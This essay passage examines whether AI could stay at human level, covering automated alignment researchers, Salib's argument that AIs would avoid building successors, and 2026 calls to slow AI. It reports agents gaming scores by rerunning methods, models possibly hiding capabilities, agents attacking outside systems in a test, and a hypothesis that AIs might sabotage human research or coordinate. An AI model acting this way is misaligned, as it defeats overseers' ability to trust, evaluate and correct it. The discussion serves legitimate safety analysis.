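Yudkowsky and other critics have argued that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too capable to trust, so developers would have to solve alignment before they could use it. Leike answered that checking research is usually easier than producing it, so people could supervise a system about as capable as themselves. Checking is easier for a proof in Lean, but this is less clearly true for an argument that a superintelligence will be safe, because nobody can test the conclusion until the superintelligence exists.

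The programme ended before anyone could find out whether its plan would work. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he helped build AI agents that study how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that these agents outperformed human researchers on the problem.

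In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which they asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on several public tests, and the agent used the score to choose its next method.

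The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy a stronger model's answers. For each fault, the researchers also kept one test secret from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

The agents' best methods beat the untrained model on all ten secret tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on the tests the agents knew about, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. But the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and the check for damage to their other abilities could miss a drop of about ten points.

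For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came much closer to the agents than the average human proposal did.

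With so many attempts, a lucky score can also be mistaken for progress. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score.

OpenAI's plan relied on weaker systems aligning stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. The result is encouraging, but the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a superintelligence would presumably be much further ahead of its supervisor.

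These agents had quick tests to guide them. If five agents share 150 attempts equally, each makes 30, which takes 15 hours at half an hour of training per attempt. But some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If every attempt needed a three-day run, the same 30 would take 90 days, however fast the agents could think. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. If it does, the human-level stage would have to last longer than we would expect from the researchers' speed.

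### AI systems that decline to build successors

AI systems might also stop at human level by their own choice. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the usual argument about dangerous AI to the AI itself. People have reason to fear a cleverer machine because they can't be sure that it will share their goals. Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a cleverer successor. (He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, and the argument doesn't depend on its having feelings.)

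Salib argues that training often produces goals that differ from the programmed one. This weakens an apparent advantage that an AI has over people, which is that it could give its successor the same programmed goal. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it competes with the original for metal. The original also cannot copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

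Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can follow the argument about the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way", until AIs can align their successors.

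He makes a partial exception for speed, and considers running on better hardware a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement". He still sees some risk, because a greatly sped-up mind might develop new priorities. AI systems that accepted the risk would become faster but not smarter, so they would be mildly transhuman minds by choice. But their speed would also shorten the stage. If alignment needs another century of research at human speed, minds running 1,000 times faster could finish it in about five weeks, not counting time spent waiting for experiments, and would then have no reason to avoid making themselves smarter.

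An AI can also gain power without a new design by copying itself. Salib points out that an exact copy can still compete with the original. If an AI wants to maximise the amount of metal that it personally bends, its copy will want to bend that metal itself.

A cautious AI might instead change itself a little at a time and undo any change that altered its goals. Salib answers that the altered version would want to keep its new goals and so would not go back. A saved copy of the original could decide whether to undo the change, but it would have to notice that the goals had changed and keep control of a smarter version of itself.

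Competition could end the stage even if most AI systems preferred not to improve themselves. If 100 different systems decide independently, and each has a 99% chance of declining to improve itself, the chance that they all decline is only 37%. Salib expects AI systems to cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and there might be very few of them at first. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research to keep new rivals from appearing. Exact copies would probably all decide the same way, which would help if they declined but make matters worse if they didn't.

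For now, companies decide what their models work on, and the models generally do it. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own measure, and Sonnet 5 worked on a model more capable than itself. Salib could fairly say that these systems don't yet pursue lasting goals of their own, but then his argument wouldn't apply until systems with such goals exist. Developers might reach superintelligence without ever building a system that cares what its successor wants.

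### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control that pace (Fortune, 2026).

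Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the companies wanted help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, so a promise to stop is worthless without penalties. Salib suggests that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each company would rather stop if it is sure that all the others will. If he is right, reliable inspection might be almost enough by itself, because it would assure each company that the others were stopping too.

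On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He cited the use of AI to build its own successors and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems during a test.

*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes the co-founder's proposal to start with independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The co-founder hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

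Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the essay. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

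The companies' own pauses have been short and partial. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it. A few days before Amodei's essay, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training to investigate unauthorised actions by their models, while working on more powerful models.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to buy time for an international agreement. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level requires a slowdown of many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter. He also doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with the companies' "nebulous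 plans" to speed up safety research with AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, criticises Amodei for asserting without argument that good choices can make the risks very small.

### A slower pace or a fixed level

Slowing progress doesn't hold AI at any particular level. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. If superintelligence is two years away at the present pace, halving the pace would put it four years away. The extra two years might be valuable for alignment research, but the human-level stage would still end.

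Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes something closer to a fixed level. When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, its developer stops certain work, and other developers pause related work until they have adequate precautions. Testing for a specific ability, such as breaking into computers, is easier than measuring general intelligence. But the scheme limits danger, which depends on speed as well as intelligence. A fast system of ordinary intelligence might fail the test by trying thousands of attacks, while a more intelligent one with no training in computer security might pass.

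To let AI become faster but not smarter, inspectors would need a measure that separates speed from intelligence. Since they can't give a model unlimited time, they could give it 10, 100 and 1,000 times the usual computing and look for the point where its score stops rising. Thurstone suggested estimating human ability in a similar way. The result would still depend on the software around the model and on the choice of tasks, since models are far better at some tasks than others. A model might also hide what it can do. Even a perfect test of individual systems could miss what a group of them can do together, and Salib warns that millions of human-level systems might act as a superintelligence if they were free to coordinate.

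A limit on the computing used for training would be easier to check. But the efficiency of AI software has recently grown about threefold a year. At that rate, developers under a fixed limit could do after five years what would have taken 243 times as much computing at the start. Regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep AI ability from rising. They could also ban research on efficiency, but then they would have to monitor what researchers work on as well as how much computing they use.

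The same trend would allow more organisations to cheat. If training a system above the permitted level costs $1 billion now, it would cost about $4 million after five years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Fast minds at the permitted level might also work out how to build such a system themselves. Evaluators can monitor only the companies that let them in. An agreement among the few leading companies might therefore hold for a year or two, but one meant to last for decades would have to bind almost everyone with a large computer.
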